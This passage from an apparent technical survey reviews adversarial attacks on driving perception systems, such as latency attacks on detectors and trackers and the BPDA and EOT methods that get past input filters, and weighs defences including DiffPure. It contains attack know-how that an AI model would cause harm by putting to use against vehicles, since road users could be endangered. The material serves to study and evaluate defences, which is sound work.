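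### Filters against an attacker who knows about them

Gu and colleagues also tested whether simple filters could protect the gate. They tried twelve settings, including JPEG compression, fewer colour levels, added noise, a median filter, and random resizing. The attacker did not know about the filters and prepared the images without them. JPEG compression at quality 50 worked best, but 85.6% of the attacked images still went to the server.

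An adaptive attacker included the filter when calculating the attack's gradient. For random filters, the attack averaged its gradient over several random versions. Compression and similar filters have no useful gradient, so the attack applied them normally but calculated the gradient as if they had left the image unchanged. The share sent to the server returned to at least 99.8% for all twelve settings.

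On clean images, the filters also lowered the small network's accuracy by up to 6.1 points and raised the share sent to the server by up to 7.5 points. Under the break-even rule, a defence with no gain under attack (G = 0) has a break-even share of 100%, so it is never worth a loss on clean frames. Measuring G against an oblivious attacker can therefore make a harmful filter look useful.

Another remedy is to limit how much work reaches the slow path. In one version that Gu and colleagues tested, the system capped total server requests from users without verified accounts and returned the small network's answer for any request it refused. Against an attacker using many false identities, the cap cut the 99th-percentile delay for legitimate server requests from 1,738 to 85 ms. However, it also refused 52.1% of legitimate requests from unverified users, and estimated accuracy on legitimate images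 fell from 89.7% to 85.5%. A car could similarly limit corrections per second, but an attacker might then use up the allowance with a decoy pattern just before the stickered sign came into view.

### Inputs that slow the detector or tracker

An attacker can slow ordinary perception software even if it has no gate. A detector proposes many overlapping boxes for each object, and a step called non-maximum suppression (NMS) compares the boxes and removes duplicates. With many boxes, doubling their number can roughly quadruple the work. *Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2022) describes one reusable perturbation that adds false objects to overload NMS while preserving the real detections. Checking whether the detector still finds the real objects might therefore miss the attack. *Overload* (2023) applied the idea to small computers of the kind used in vehicles. Its largest slowdown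 was tenfold, according to the survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026).

*SlowTrack* (2023) also targets the tracker, creating false objects that it keeps in memory across frames. The work therefore builds up even if the software limits the number of boxes per frame. According to the survey, the attack slowed the whole camera pipeline by a factor of 28 on average, and the simulated car crashed in about 95% of cases. *SlowTrack* leaves open whether the attack would work in the physical world. *SlowPerception* (2024) reports an average perception delay of 2.5 seconds when a projector cast the attack pattern into real driving scenes.

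A large slowdown in one component may matter little to the whole system. A stage that normally takes 5% of the total time must become 21 times slower to double the total. In an independent test described in the survey, four NMS attacks did not transfer between YOLO versions or model sizes. By that test's estimate, NMS running on a GPU could not use up a budget of 100 to 500 ms. Removing NMS doesn't remove the threat, though. *TrackFlood* (2026) shows that the delay can move to the tracker. Its milder attack lengthened total processing time by at most 47% with one common tracker and caused no missed deadlines at 33 ms per frame.

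Input correction is one possible countermeasure. In the independent test, a diffusion-based purifier cut the number of boxes left after NMS from between 152 and 300 to 5, the same as on clean images. But the test didn't measure processing time, including the purifier's own, and it didn't include an adaptive attacker. Hardening has been timed. Wang and colleagues used it to bring a detector under attack back up from 13 to 43 frames a second on a Jetson Orin NX, a small computer for vehicles and robots, with the loss of clean accuracy described above.

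Limiting the work that enters a slow stage gives a firmer guarantee, provided the software applies the limit before the slow calculation. Limiting the boxes that leave NMS protects the tracker to some extent but doesn't make NMS faster. *TrackShield* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) combined a permanent limit on the tracker's matching work with a gated response that deletes suspicious new tracks. Under a SlowTrack attack on recorded video, this cut average tracking time from 139.90 to 6.27 ms and the share of frames that took longer than 50 ms from 100% to 0.7%. The permanent limit alone still left 79.6% of frames over 50 ms, so most of the reduction in slow frames depended on the gate.

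On clean video, TrackShield added about 1 ms per frame and lowered a standard tracking score from 57.57 to 56.51. The loss in tracking was much larger once the gate had triggered. In one attacked test, the response was active in 341 of 400 frames and deleted all 1,361 tracks that began in those frames, whether the objects were real or false. A car using TrackShield would meet its processing deadlines during the attack but could not start tracking a pedestrian who had just stepped into the road.

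## Still-image experiments with filters and saliency-guided repair

The break-even rule depends on the loss on clean frames and the gain under attack, and most measurements of these come from still photographs. Researchers alter a photograph in software, apply a correction, and check whether a classifier labels it correctly. These tests make defences easy to compare, but they include no motion, and most of the attacks make small changes across the whole image instead of adding a sticker.

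### What simple filters remove

JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns ranging from smooth to finely striped, and rounds the strength of each pattern, with the coarsest rounding for the finest patterns. Small perturbations consist largely of fine patterns, so the rounding removes much of the perturbation. It also removes real fine detail, which makes up most of the image of a pedestrian only 15 pixels tall.

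Bit-depth reduction rounds each colour value to one of a smaller set of levels. Reducing an ordinary image to three bits per colour cuts 256 levels to 8, spaced about 36 of the original levels apart. If an attacker shifts a value by 8 levels, it usually still rounds to the same result. But the shift pushes roughly one value in five across a rounding threshold, and the filter then enlarges the change to about 36 levels. Rounding can also erase low-contrast edges, such as the outline of a dark coat against a dark road.

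A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, often a square of nine pixels. It removes specks that cover fewer than half of those pixels and keeps straight edges sharp, but it also removes thin lines, including the strokes of letters on a distant sign. Xu, Evans and Qi used median filtering and bit-depth reduction in 2017, mainly for the feature-squeezing detector described earlier.

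Random resizing and padding, which Xie and colleagues proposed in 2017, moves the perturbation instead of removing it. For a network that takes images 299 pixels wide, the method enlarges the image to a random width of up to 330 pixels and places it at a random position in a slightly larger black frame. This destroys little detail. When the method works, it is because many perturbations depend on the exact position and scale of each pixel.

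A denoiser can learn to separate perturbations from texture. Liao and colleagues (2018) found that matching the clean image pixel by pixel wasn't enough, because small leftover errors grow as they pass through the classifier's layers. They therefore trained their high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD) to make the classifier's internal features on the repaired image match those on the clean original. HGD won the defence track of a competition at the 2017 NIPS conference. Because it learns from examples of attacks, it may leave an unfamiliar perturbation in place or smooth away detail that resembles a perturbation.

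These filters probably wouldn't remove the stickers from the stop sign, although only tests on road scenes can confirm this. Bit-depth reduction leaves black and white unchanged because they lie at the ends of the brightness scale, and JPEG compression preserves large, high-contrast shapes. A median filter could erase a sticker only when the sign is so far away that the sticker covers just a few pixels, and it would then erase the lettering too. Random resizing changes the sign's size by about 10% at most, whereas the sign's image grows sixfold as a car drives from 60 m to 10 m away, and Eykholt and colleagues had already optimised their stickers over many distances.

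### Early results against oblivious attackers

*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) tested five corrections on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The classifier, a standard ResNet-50 network, labelled 76% of clean images correctly. Without a defence, it mislabelled nearly every attacked image.

Three of the corrections were simple: JPEG compression, bit-depth reduction, and averaging the network's predictions over 30 random crops. The other two rebuilt the image. Total variation minimisation keeps a random half of the pixels and computes the smoothest image that fits them. Image quilting replaces every 5 by 5 patch with a similar one from a database of a million patches taken from clean photographs, so none of the pixels the attacker changed remain.

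Cropping recovered the right label for 40 to 60% of attacked images, and the two rebuilding methods for 30 to 40%. The results improved greatly when Guo and colleagues retrained the network on images corrected the same way, with quilting then resisting 80 to 90% of attacks. However, they had computed those attacks on the original network. When they computed new attacks on the retrained networks, still ignoring the correction, even the best corrections recovered at most about 50%, and JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction did poorly.

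The retrained networks also lost accuracy on clean images. With quilting, clean accuracy was 69.7%, about 6 points below the original network, and accuracy under an iterated version of FGSM was 33.2%. If the original network's accuracy under that attack was close to zero, quilting would improve overall accuracy only when at least about one frame in six is under attack. Cropping and total variation minimisation each reduced clean accuracy by about 10 points.

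In all of these tests, the attacker was unaware of the defence. Guo and colleagues expected their best methods, quilting and total variation minimisation, to withstand an adaptive attacker too, because neither has a usable gradient and both involve random choices. An attacker would need a perturbation that works for every possible outcome of those choices.

### Attacks that take the filter into account

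Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how to get around both obstacles, with the two techniques that Gu and colleagues later used against the filters in *GateDrain*. Let g be the filter and f the classifier, so the defended system computes f(g(x)). PGD needs the gradient of this combination, and a rounding step such as JPEG compression gives a gradient that is zero almost everywhere. But a useful filter returns an image that resembles its input, so g(x) ≈ x. The attacker can therefore apply the real filter when computing the output and pretend that it did nothing when computing the gradient:

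∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

This is the simplest form of backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Each step points in a slightly wrong direction, but the attack still succeeds over many steps. If the filter changes the image too much for this shortcut, the attacker can use any smooth function that behaves roughly like the filter.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with randomness by averaging the gradient over many samples of the random transformation t:

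∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))]

The resulting perturbation works for most versions of the transformation, so the attacker doesn't need to know which one the defence will choose. Eykholt and colleagues used the same principle for their stickers.

EOT defeated cropping, BPDA defeated JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction, and the two combined defeated total variation minimisation and quilting. Accuracy with the strongest of these five corrections fell to 0% at the smallest perturbation that Guo and colleagues had considered. Random resizing and padding also failed. Xie and colleagues had tried an attack that covered a small, fixed set of resizings, which left 32.8% accuracy, and had dismissed an attack over many more as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the network ten times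 out of ten.

Attacking HGD required neither technique, because its denoiser is an ordinary neural network with a usable gradient. In a separate 2018 note, Athalye and Carlini ran PGD through the denoiser and classifier together and reduced accuracy to 0%.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on missing or misleading gradients. They broke six of those completely and the seventh partially. They could not reduce the robustness claimed for Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training.

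Papers on new defences then began to include adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) circumvented thirteen defences whose inventors had already tried to test them with adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, and the paper concludes that nobody can automate such attacks. An adaptive test by a defence's inventors is better evidence than one that ignores the defence, but the result depends on how hard they looked for a weakness.

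### Attackers without gradients

BPDA and EOT need the model's gradients, which an attacker on the road would rarely have. Guo and colleagues also note that in most practical settings an adversary has no direct access to the model. If so, a filter that fails against an adaptive attacker might still protect a car.

Their own transfer test doesn't show how much of the protection came from the filters. They computed attacks on ResNet-50, then filtered the images with a combination of cropping, total variation minimisation and quilting before giving them to Inception-v4. Accuracy was 75% on clean images and about 71% on attacked ones. They reported no results for Inception-v4 without the filters, and some of the attacks would have failed to transfer anyway.

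Guesmi and Shafique (2025) ran a harder test in *DRIFT*. They attacked four ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional networks and two transformers (a newer design), then compressed the altered images as JPEGs at quality 50. The attacks changed no pixel value by more than 4/255. They included MI-FGSM, which adds momentum to iterated FGSM to help attacks transfer between models, and Square, which uses no gradients and instead tries random coloured squares, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

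| Classifier behind JPEG | Clean images | PGD, oblivious | MI-FGSM, oblivious | Square, oblivious | PGD, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-v2 (convolutional) | 45% | 41% | 24% | 8% | 0% |
| Inception-v3 (convolutional) | 77% | 38% | 14% | 6% | 0% |
| DeiT-S (transformer) | 81% | 19% | 9% | 66% | 0% |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 74% | 35% | 22% | 59% | 0% |

JPEG compression preserved much of the accuracy under plain PGD but much less under MI-FGSM, although neither attack accounted for the compression. The Square attack left the two convolutional networks with less than 10% accuracy, probably because its flat squares contain little of the fine detail that compression removes. The two transformers withstood it much better, so the result depends on the network as well as the filter.

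These oblivious tests probably understate the threat from attackers without gradient access. If the attacker can query the defended system, each output reflects the filter's effect, so the search adapts to it automatically. An attacker who bought the same car might be able to run these queries by feeding images to its computer on a workbench, which would avoid the impractical task of printing 5,000 stickers and driving past each one. A transfer attacker can also guess the filter. JPEG compression is an obvious candidate, and the attacker could add it to a public model and run BPDA there.

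So a lack of gradients makes an attack harder, but it doesn't restore the protection measured in the early experiments.

### DRIFT and filters with conflicting gradients

EOT works because different random filters usually have similar gradients, so their average still points in a useful direction. Guesmi and Shafique tried to remove this similarity. DRIFT places four small learned filters in front of an unchanged classifier and picks one at random for each image. A filter adds a learned adjustment to the image:

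f(x) = x + Conv₂(ReLU(Conv₁(x)))

The Conv₁ and Conv₂ layers combine each pixel with its immediate neighbours, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The filters are trained to preserve the correct labels on clean and attacked images. Two further penalties grow with the squared cosine of the angle between different filters' gradients, which pushes the gradients towards right angles to each other.

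The accuracies were as follows. AutoAttack is a standard collection of strong attacks, and both adaptive attacks used EOT.

| Classifier with DRIFT | Clean images | PGD, oblivious | PGD, adaptive | AutoAttack, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-v2 | 84.7% | 76.2% | 53.8% | 50.1% |
| Inception-v3 | 81.0% | 76.8% | 50.4% | 49.7% |
| DeiT-S | 82.4% | 76.7% | 48.2% | 48.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.5% | 74.7% | 56.7% | 54.9% |

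These results are much better than JPEG compression's, mostly because of the penalties on similar gradients. Without the penalties, accuracy under adaptive PGD was below 10% on all four networks. The clean scores are high, but the comparison omits the undefended classifiers, so it doesn't give the loss L.

The adaptive scores are probably too high because the main test averaged the gradient over only five random draws from the four filters. If each filter is equally likely, five draws miss at least one of them about three times out of four. When Guesmi and Shafique tested more draws on ViT-B/16, accuracy fell from 57.6% with five draws to 44.4% with ten and 38.6% with twenty. An attacker could instead run each of the four filters once per step to get the exact average.

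The paper's text highlights a higher score of 60.2% on ResNet-v2 under an attack that combines BPDA with EOT. But DRIFT's filters have ordinary gradients, so BPDA weakens the attack by replacing a correct gradient with an approximation.

Another sign that a stronger attack exists is that VMI-FGSM, an oblivious method designed to transfer well between models, left ResNet-v2 with 53.4% accuracy, about the same as adaptive PGD. Athalye and colleagues treat it as a warning when attackers who know less do better, because extra knowledge should make an attack stronger. Here the two results are roughly equal, which suggests that adaptive PGD made poor use of the extra information.

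The theory behind DRIFT has a related gap because it only bounds how well an attack computed on one filter works on the others, while an adaptive attacker uses all of them. If the gradients for four filters have the same length and are at right angles to each other, their sum has a cosine of 1/√4 = 0.5 with each. A small step along that sum can therefore raise the error for all four filters at once.

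The test set also seems small. Most of the scores for JPEG compression are whole multiples of 1/189, which suggests 189 images per network. The margin of error on a score near 50% would then be about 7 points either way.

Guesmi and Shafique report that DRIFT takes 0.4 ms per image, compared with several seconds for DiffPure, a purifier based on a diffusion model, but they don't name the processor. The figure is plausible for the filter alone, which needs about 43 million multiplications for a 224 by 224 image, roughly 1% of what ResNet-50 needs. A full-HD camera frame has 41 times as many pixels, so at the same rate the filter would take about 17 ms, still within most of the time limits in the earlier table of driving situations. DRIFT is therefore a serious candidate on speed, but its robustness needs an independent test.

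### Blurring the pixels behind a wrong label

Kao and colleagues look for the pixels responsible for the wrong label and repair mainly those, whereas filters and denoisers process the whole image. Their method adapts iGOS (integrated gradients optimised saliency), a technique for explaining a network's output.

The method starts with the attacked image x′, a blurred copy b, and the label c that the network gives to x′. A mask M assigns each pixel a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights determine a blend of the two images:

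φ(M) = M ⊙ x′ + (1 − M) ⊙ b

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The attacked pixel stays where M is 1, and the blurred pixel replaces it where M is 0. With a weight of 0.7 on the attacked pixel, an attacked value of 200 and a blurred value of 120 give 176.

The computer then adjusts the mask step by step to lower the network's score for the label c:

minimise f_c(φ(M)) over M, with 0 ≤ M ≤ 1

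At each step it uses an integrated gradient, which averages the gradient over several blends. The finished blend goes back to the classifier, which should now return the original label.

The original iGOS also penalises masks that blur a large area or have ragged edges, because it is meant to show people a compact region. Kao and colleagues removed both penalties because a perturbation can consist of scattered pixels. The formula then allows the mask to blur the whole object, so they end the search once the score for c has dropped by a certain amount. They note that too many steps destroy the features needed for the right label.

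They also tried a guide that takes less computation, Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heatmap from the network's last convolutional layer. In these versions, the method deletes or blurs randomly chosen pixels in the highlighted area, repeats this several times, and combines the resulting predictions.

All versions were tested on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Mini-ImageNet, which here means a selection of 15 ImageNet classes. The attacks were FGSM, PGD, BIM (an iterated FGSM) and Carlini-Wagner (CW), which searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. Counting variants that measure the size of a change differently, there were seven attacks. The table lists the lowest and highest share of attacked images that each method corrected.

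| Correction | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Mini-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder (a learned denoiser) | 0.50–0.76 | 0.29–0.73 | 0.64–0.71 |
| JPEG compression | 0.00–0.13 | 0.00–0.40 | 0.26–0.87 |
| Blurring the whole image | 0.39–0.62 | 0.22–0.32 | 0.11–0.32 |
| Deleting random pixels | 0.26–0.39 | 0.12–0.25 | 0.18–0.40 |
| Grad-CAM, blurring | 0.25–0.40 | 0.22–0.57 | 0.33–0.75 |
| Grad-CAM, deleting | 0.23–0.41 | 0.14–0.28 | 0.19–0.43 |
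| Integrated Grad-CAM, blurring | 0.25–0.43 | 0.20–0.45 | 0.44–0.75 |
| Integrated Grad-CAM, deleting | 0.24–0.39 | 0.19–0.33 | 0.18–0.46 |
| iGOS | 0.85–0.97 | 0.47–0.87 | 0.50–0.87 |
| iGOS with JPEG compression | 0.88–0.97 | 0.42–0.94 | 0.73–0.98 |

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, iGOS clearly beat the alternatives. On Mini-ImageNet, it needed JPEG compression to do so. Without compression, it did worse than the autoencoder against three of the seven attacks, although the paper's text states that iGOS had the highest success rate against all seven. On the much smaller CIFAR-10 images, adding compression worsened iGOS's results against four attacks.

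The Grad-CAM versions didn't reliably beat the simple baselines. For all seven attacks on MNIST, blurring only the area highlighted by Integrated Grad-CAM worked less well than blurring the entire image. Kao and colleagues suggest that each image needs its own settings, but they found no rule for choosing them.

The Mini-ImageNet figures also seem to rest on very few images. Most of the figures match fractions with a denominator between 23 and 29. For example, the lowest score for iGOS with JPEG compression, 0.731, matches 19/26. If that score comes from 26 images, the true rate could be between about 0.54 and 0.86.

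Because Kao and colleagues assumed a perfect detector, the table shows the gain under attack but does not account for any loss on clean images. The attacks were also oblivious, meaning that the attacker did not know about the repair. An attacker who did might put the evidence for the wrong label on top of the evidence for the right one, so that blurring removes both. Stickers on a stop sign already do this to some extent, because they sit on the sign's face next to the lettering. None of the three datasets contains driving scenes.

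The missing running times matter because the mask requires an optimisation for every image. If, for example, the search took 20 steps and each step averaged the gradient over 10 blends, the repair would need 200 passes forwards and backwards through the network. At 5 ms each, these would take one second. The real time could be much lower, but running times should be measured and reported for a method promoted mainly for its speed.

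### Attacking the image a second time

*Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* uses a simpler idea that doesn't depend on the type of input. Many attacks search for the smallest change that makes the model mislabel an image, so the altered image ends up just past the boundary between the right label and a wrong one. A second small change, away from the wrong label, should move the image back across. *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure* (2019) had already proposed an adversarial transformation of the input as a defence.

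With FGSM as the second attack, the formula is

x″ = x′ + ε · sign(∇L(θ, x′, y′))

where y′ is the wrong label that the network currently returns. The defender doesn't need to know the right label, because the formula only lowers confidence in the current one. The computer calculates the gradient once and then increases ε in small steps until the label changes. In the other two versions it recalculates the gradient at every step, using either BIM or DeepFool, an attack that estimates the nearest boundary and moves towards it.

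The experiments covered seven attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with 1,000 successfully attacked images for each combination. When the attacker wanted any wrong label, the method recovered the correct label in at least 91% of cases. Results were similar whether or not the second attack used the same scheme as the first. On CIFAR-10, the FGSM version corrected 99 to 100% of the images, compared with 58 to 94% for the best iGOS results, although the images and trained networks were not identical.

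The second push was usually tiny. FGSM attacks on CIFAR-10 changed an image by 1.139 on average (the square root of the summed squared changes), while the push needed to undo them averaged about 0.006. This supports the idea that the attacked images lay very close to a boundary.

The method did worse when the attacker aimed for a particular wrong label. For ImageNet, the table shows the share of labels the FGSM version recovered, grouped by how the network had ranked the attacker's chosen label on the clean image. HopSkipJump is an attack that uses only the labels returned by queries.

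| First attack | Second-ranked label | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 0.997 | 0.952 | 0.915 | 0.891 |
| CW | 0.972 | 0.891 | 0.849 | 0.833 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.728 | 0.602 | 0.565 | 0.517 |
| FGSM | 0.917 | 0.390 | 0.251 | 0.156 |

FGSM moves the image in a straight line and often ends up far from its starting point. A third label's region may then lie between the regions of the wrong and right labels, and the second attack stops there. In a car, the label for the stickered stop sign could change from "Speed Limit 45" to "Yield".

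This weakness matters on the road because a physical attack, such as a sticker, has to work from different distances and in different light, so its designer has to push the image past the boundary by some margin. An attacker who knows about the method could also keep altering the image after its label has changed, or alter it so that the nearest other label is wrong too. The experiments don't include such an attacker.

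Clean images are also a problem, because the method keeps altering an image until its label changes. If the detector mistakenly flags a clean stop sign, the correction will almost certainly replace the right label with a wrong one. The paper combined the method with a detector called A²D, which also attacks each image and measures how hard it is to change the label. On ImageNet, the version of the detector with the fewest false alarms flagged 11.4% of clean images, which reduced accuracy on clean images to 88.6%. Accuracy on attacked images averaged 95.5%. If the network would otherwise have labelled every clean image correctly and every attacked one wrongly, the combination improves overall accuracy only when more than about 11% of frames are under attack. At 30 frames a second, the false alarms would change the labels of about 200 clean frames a minute.

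The amount of computation depends on the version. FGSM needs one gradient and up to 1,000 forward passes, BIM takes 10 gradient steps, and DeepFool takes up to 100 steps, each with gradients for several labels. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* gives no running times. At an assumed 5 ms per forward pass, the longest FGSM search would take five seconds, which is longer than the car's approach to the sign. A binary search could find the label change in about ten passes, provided the label changes only once along the way. That would take roughly 50 ms plus the time for one gradient, close to what the tighter driving situations allow.

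## Still-image experiments with generative purifiers

Purification rebuilds the input with a generative model and does not depend on an assumption about how far the attack pushed the image past a decision boundary. To be useful in a car, the model has to remove the attack from an image of a stop sign, keep the sign recognizable, and finish in time for the car to respond.

### Autoencoders and GANs

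Meng and Chen's MagNet (2017) used an autoencoder, a network that encodes an image and reconstructs it from the code. It learned from clean images only, so it tended to reproduce their regular structure and lose small irregularities. Defense-GAN, which Samangouei and colleagues proposed in 2018, used a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator G turns a short code z into an image. It searched for the code whose image best matched the input x′:

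minimise ‖G(z) − x′‖² over z

In Defense-GAN, the classifier saw only the generator's output, G(z), so no pixel of the attacked image reached it directly. But the search for z took many steps for every image and could succeed only if the generator could produce the scene. Defense-GAN was the defence that Athalye and colleagues broke only partially, in a test on handwritten digits.

In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) compared their purifier, DiffPure, with several generative models on photographs of faces. The classifier had to detect glasses, and the attack used BPDA and EOT to change pixel values by up to 16/255.

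| Purifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 99.4% | 0.0% |
| GAN, code found by search | 97.8% | 10.8% |
| GAN, code from an encoder, then search | 99.4% | 26.4% |
| GAN, code from an encoder only | 94.0% | 75.0% |
| DiffPure | 93.8% | 90.6% |

The purifiers with the highest clean accuracy had low robust accuracy, probably because a model that reproduces its input very faithfully also reproduces the attack. Diffusion models have the same trade-off, but they also have a setting that controls it.

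### How DiffPure repairs an image

To build a diffusion model, developers add noise to clean images and train a network to predict that noise. The trained model can then generate an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. DiffPure adds noise to the input image and starts partway through this process.

It first adds random noise up to a time t*, on a scale where 0 is the original image and 1 is pure noise:

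x(t*) = √α(t*) · x′ + √(1 − α(t*)) · ε

Here x′ is the attacked image, ε is noise drawn from a normal distribution, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as t* grows. For ImageNet, Nie and colleagues set t* to 0.15. With the usual noise schedule, the image keeps about 89% of its contrast, and the noise has a standard deviation equivalent to about 66 of the 255 brightness levels. The attacks in their ImageNet test changed each value by at most 4 levels.

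DiffPure then runs the process backwards from t* to 0. At each step, the network estimates the score, which is the direction in which to move the noisy image to make it more typical of the training data at that noise level. DiffPure moves the image slightly in that direction and adds a little fresh noise. After the last step, it passes the repaired image to the classifier.

DiffPure can use an existing diffusion model and classifier without retraining either. It also needs no examples of attacks, unlike the denoiser HGD.

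### What the theorem guarantees

Let p_t be the distribution of clean images after noise has been added up to time t, and q_t the same for attacked images. Nie and colleagues prove that

∂/∂t D_KL(p_t ‖ q_t) ≤ 0

where D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. As the noise increases, noisy clean images and noisy attacked images become harder to tell apart. At some noise level, the difference falls below any chosen limit.

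The theorem doesn't show that the difference is small at the t* that DiffPure uses. In the ImageNet example, the noise is 16 times as large as the attack in any one pixel, but when a network adds up many pixels, a coordinated attack accumulates while random noise largely cancels out. Summed across 150,000 values, an attack that uses its full budget everywhere could have more than 20 times the typical effect of the noise. So the noisy image can still contain a lot of information about the attack.

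The theorem also doesn't guarantee the right label. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) point out in *NADD* that a repaired image can look like ordinary data and still belong to a different class from the original. For example, a stop sign could come back as an ordinary speed limit sign.

A second theorem limits the distance between the repaired image x̂ and the clean image x. With high probability,

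‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + C₁ · √(e^{2γ(t*)} − 1) + C₂ · γ(t*)

where δ is the attack, γ grows with t*, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The right-hand side equals the size of the attack when t* is 0 and only increases from there. The formula therefore limits the damage that purification can do, but it doesn't prove that purification brings the image closer to the clean one. At the ImageNet setting, the middle term alone is more than 20 times the size of the largest permitted attack.

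*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) mapped how purifiers respond to small changes in an image and found that they rarely restored the original response. More often they smoothed the perturbation into a consistent change in one direction. A classifier may still label such an image correctly, even though the purifier has only weakened the attack.

### Choosing the amount of noise

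Noise destroys fine detail before large shapes. A small t* can leave part of the attack in place, while a large one erases features that distinguish one class from another. The model then replaces those features with whatever its training data make likely. On a distant sign, the erased features may be a few pixels of lettering. *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (2022) describes the same trade-off, and *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) argues that most earlier diffusion purifiers damage image content too much.

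On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues found that raising t* from 0.075 to 0.1 increased robust accuracy from 77.4% to 81.4% under an attack with BPDA and EOT, but reduced clean accuracy from 91.0% to 89.0%. By the break-even rule, the extra noise improves overall accuracy only if more than about a third of images are attacked.

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, tested a wider range of noise levels on CIFAR-10, from t* = 0.03 to 0.3. As noise increased, clean accuracy fell throughout, while robust accuracy rose until t* reached about 0.2 and then fell.

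*Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) describes a method called SSNI, which sets the noise level separately for each input from the size of the diffusion model's score. If the score reliably distinguished attacked frames from clean ones, a car could add little noise to ordinary frames. An adaptive attacker would then try to make the stickered sign look as though it needed little noise, much as they would try to fool a gate.

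The stickers themselves are a harder problem than these attacks, because their large, high-contrast shapes would remain visible under the noise DiffPure adds. The diffusion model may also have been trained on many photographs of signs with stickers or graffiti, in which case it wouldn't tend to remove them. Nie and colleagues note a related weakness, that DiffPure can't defend against changes in colour. None of their experiments included a printed patch.

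### Results against unfamiliar attacks

In the original experiments on CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 8/255, DiffPure kept 70.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 65.2% for the best hardened network of the same design that used no extra training data. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4/255, it kept 40.9% with a ResNet-50 classifier and 44.4% with the larger WideResNet-50-2.

DiffPure lowered the ResNet-50's clean accuracy on ImageNet by roughly 8 points, to 67.8% from the standard model's 76% or so. If the undefended network scored close to zero under attack, DiffPure would be worth using on every frame only if at least about one frame in six was under attack.

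DiffPure's main advantage over hardening was against attacks the developers had not prepared for. Nie and colleagues tested several defences on CIFAR-10 against two kinds of pixel change and against StAdv, an attack that slightly bends the image instead of changing its colours. A network hardened against max-norm attacks scored 49.0% under that kind of attack but 4.8% under StAdv. DiffPure scored 70.0% under max-norm attacks and 55.0% under StAdv. This matters for driving because developers can't know what an attacker will stick to a sign.

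Another experiment suggests that much of the measured robustness came from randomness. When Nie and colleagues removed the fresh noise from the reverse process, clean accuracy hardly changed, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 70.6% to 39.9%. Random steps may remove the adversarial perturbation more thoroughly, or they may only make the defence harder to attack, and it would take a better attack to test which explanation is right.

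### Tests with better gradients

An adaptive attacker needs the gradient of the whole defence, including every reverse step. Calculating it directly requires storing the intermediate results of each step, which can exceed a GPU's memory with 100 or more steps. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation and needs a fixed amount of memory. The gradient's accuracy depends on the numerical solver, and errors weaken the attack.

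Lee and Kim calculated the gradient through a shorter version of the reverse process, which removes the same total noise in fewer, larger steps, and then tested the resulting images on the full defence. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255. ADP is the purifier from *Adversarial purification with Score-based generative models*, GDMP is from *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification*, and DISCO predicts each pixel's clean colour from its surroundings.

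| Defence | Earlier test | Robust accuracy, earlier test | Robust accuracy, direct gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Adjoint method | 74.4% | 46.8% |
| GDMP | BPDA | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| ADP | BPDA | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| DISCO | BPDA | 47.2% | 0.0% |

BPDA's approximation suits JPEG compression, which hardly changes the image. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* shows that diffusion purifiers change even clean images much more, which makes the approximation poor. A nominally adaptive attack that uses BPDA against a diffusion purifier can therefore be quite weak.

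Measured accuracy depended on the attack as well as the gradient. DiffPure's accuracy was 63.6% under AutoAttack and 46.8% under PGD with EOT. Lee and Kim recommend evaluating diffusion purifiers using PGD with EOT, with direct gradients wherever memory allows.

Their results for GDMP show how a weak test can lead developers to the wrong design. GDMP pulls the image towards the original input during the reverse process, to preserve its content. Lee and Kim compared two versions of this guidance with none at all:

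| Guidance | Clean accuracy | BPDA | PGD with EOT, direct gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 75.2% | 38.4% |
| Match pixel values | 90.0% | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| Match local structure | 93.8% | 74.0% | 6.9% |

Guiding the purifier to match the original input's local structure raises clean accuracy by 6 points but removes most of the protection against the stronger attack, because the original input contains the adversarial perturbation and the guidance helps restore it. Evaluation with BPDA, the weaker attack, shows almost no loss of robustness.

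### Comparison with hardening

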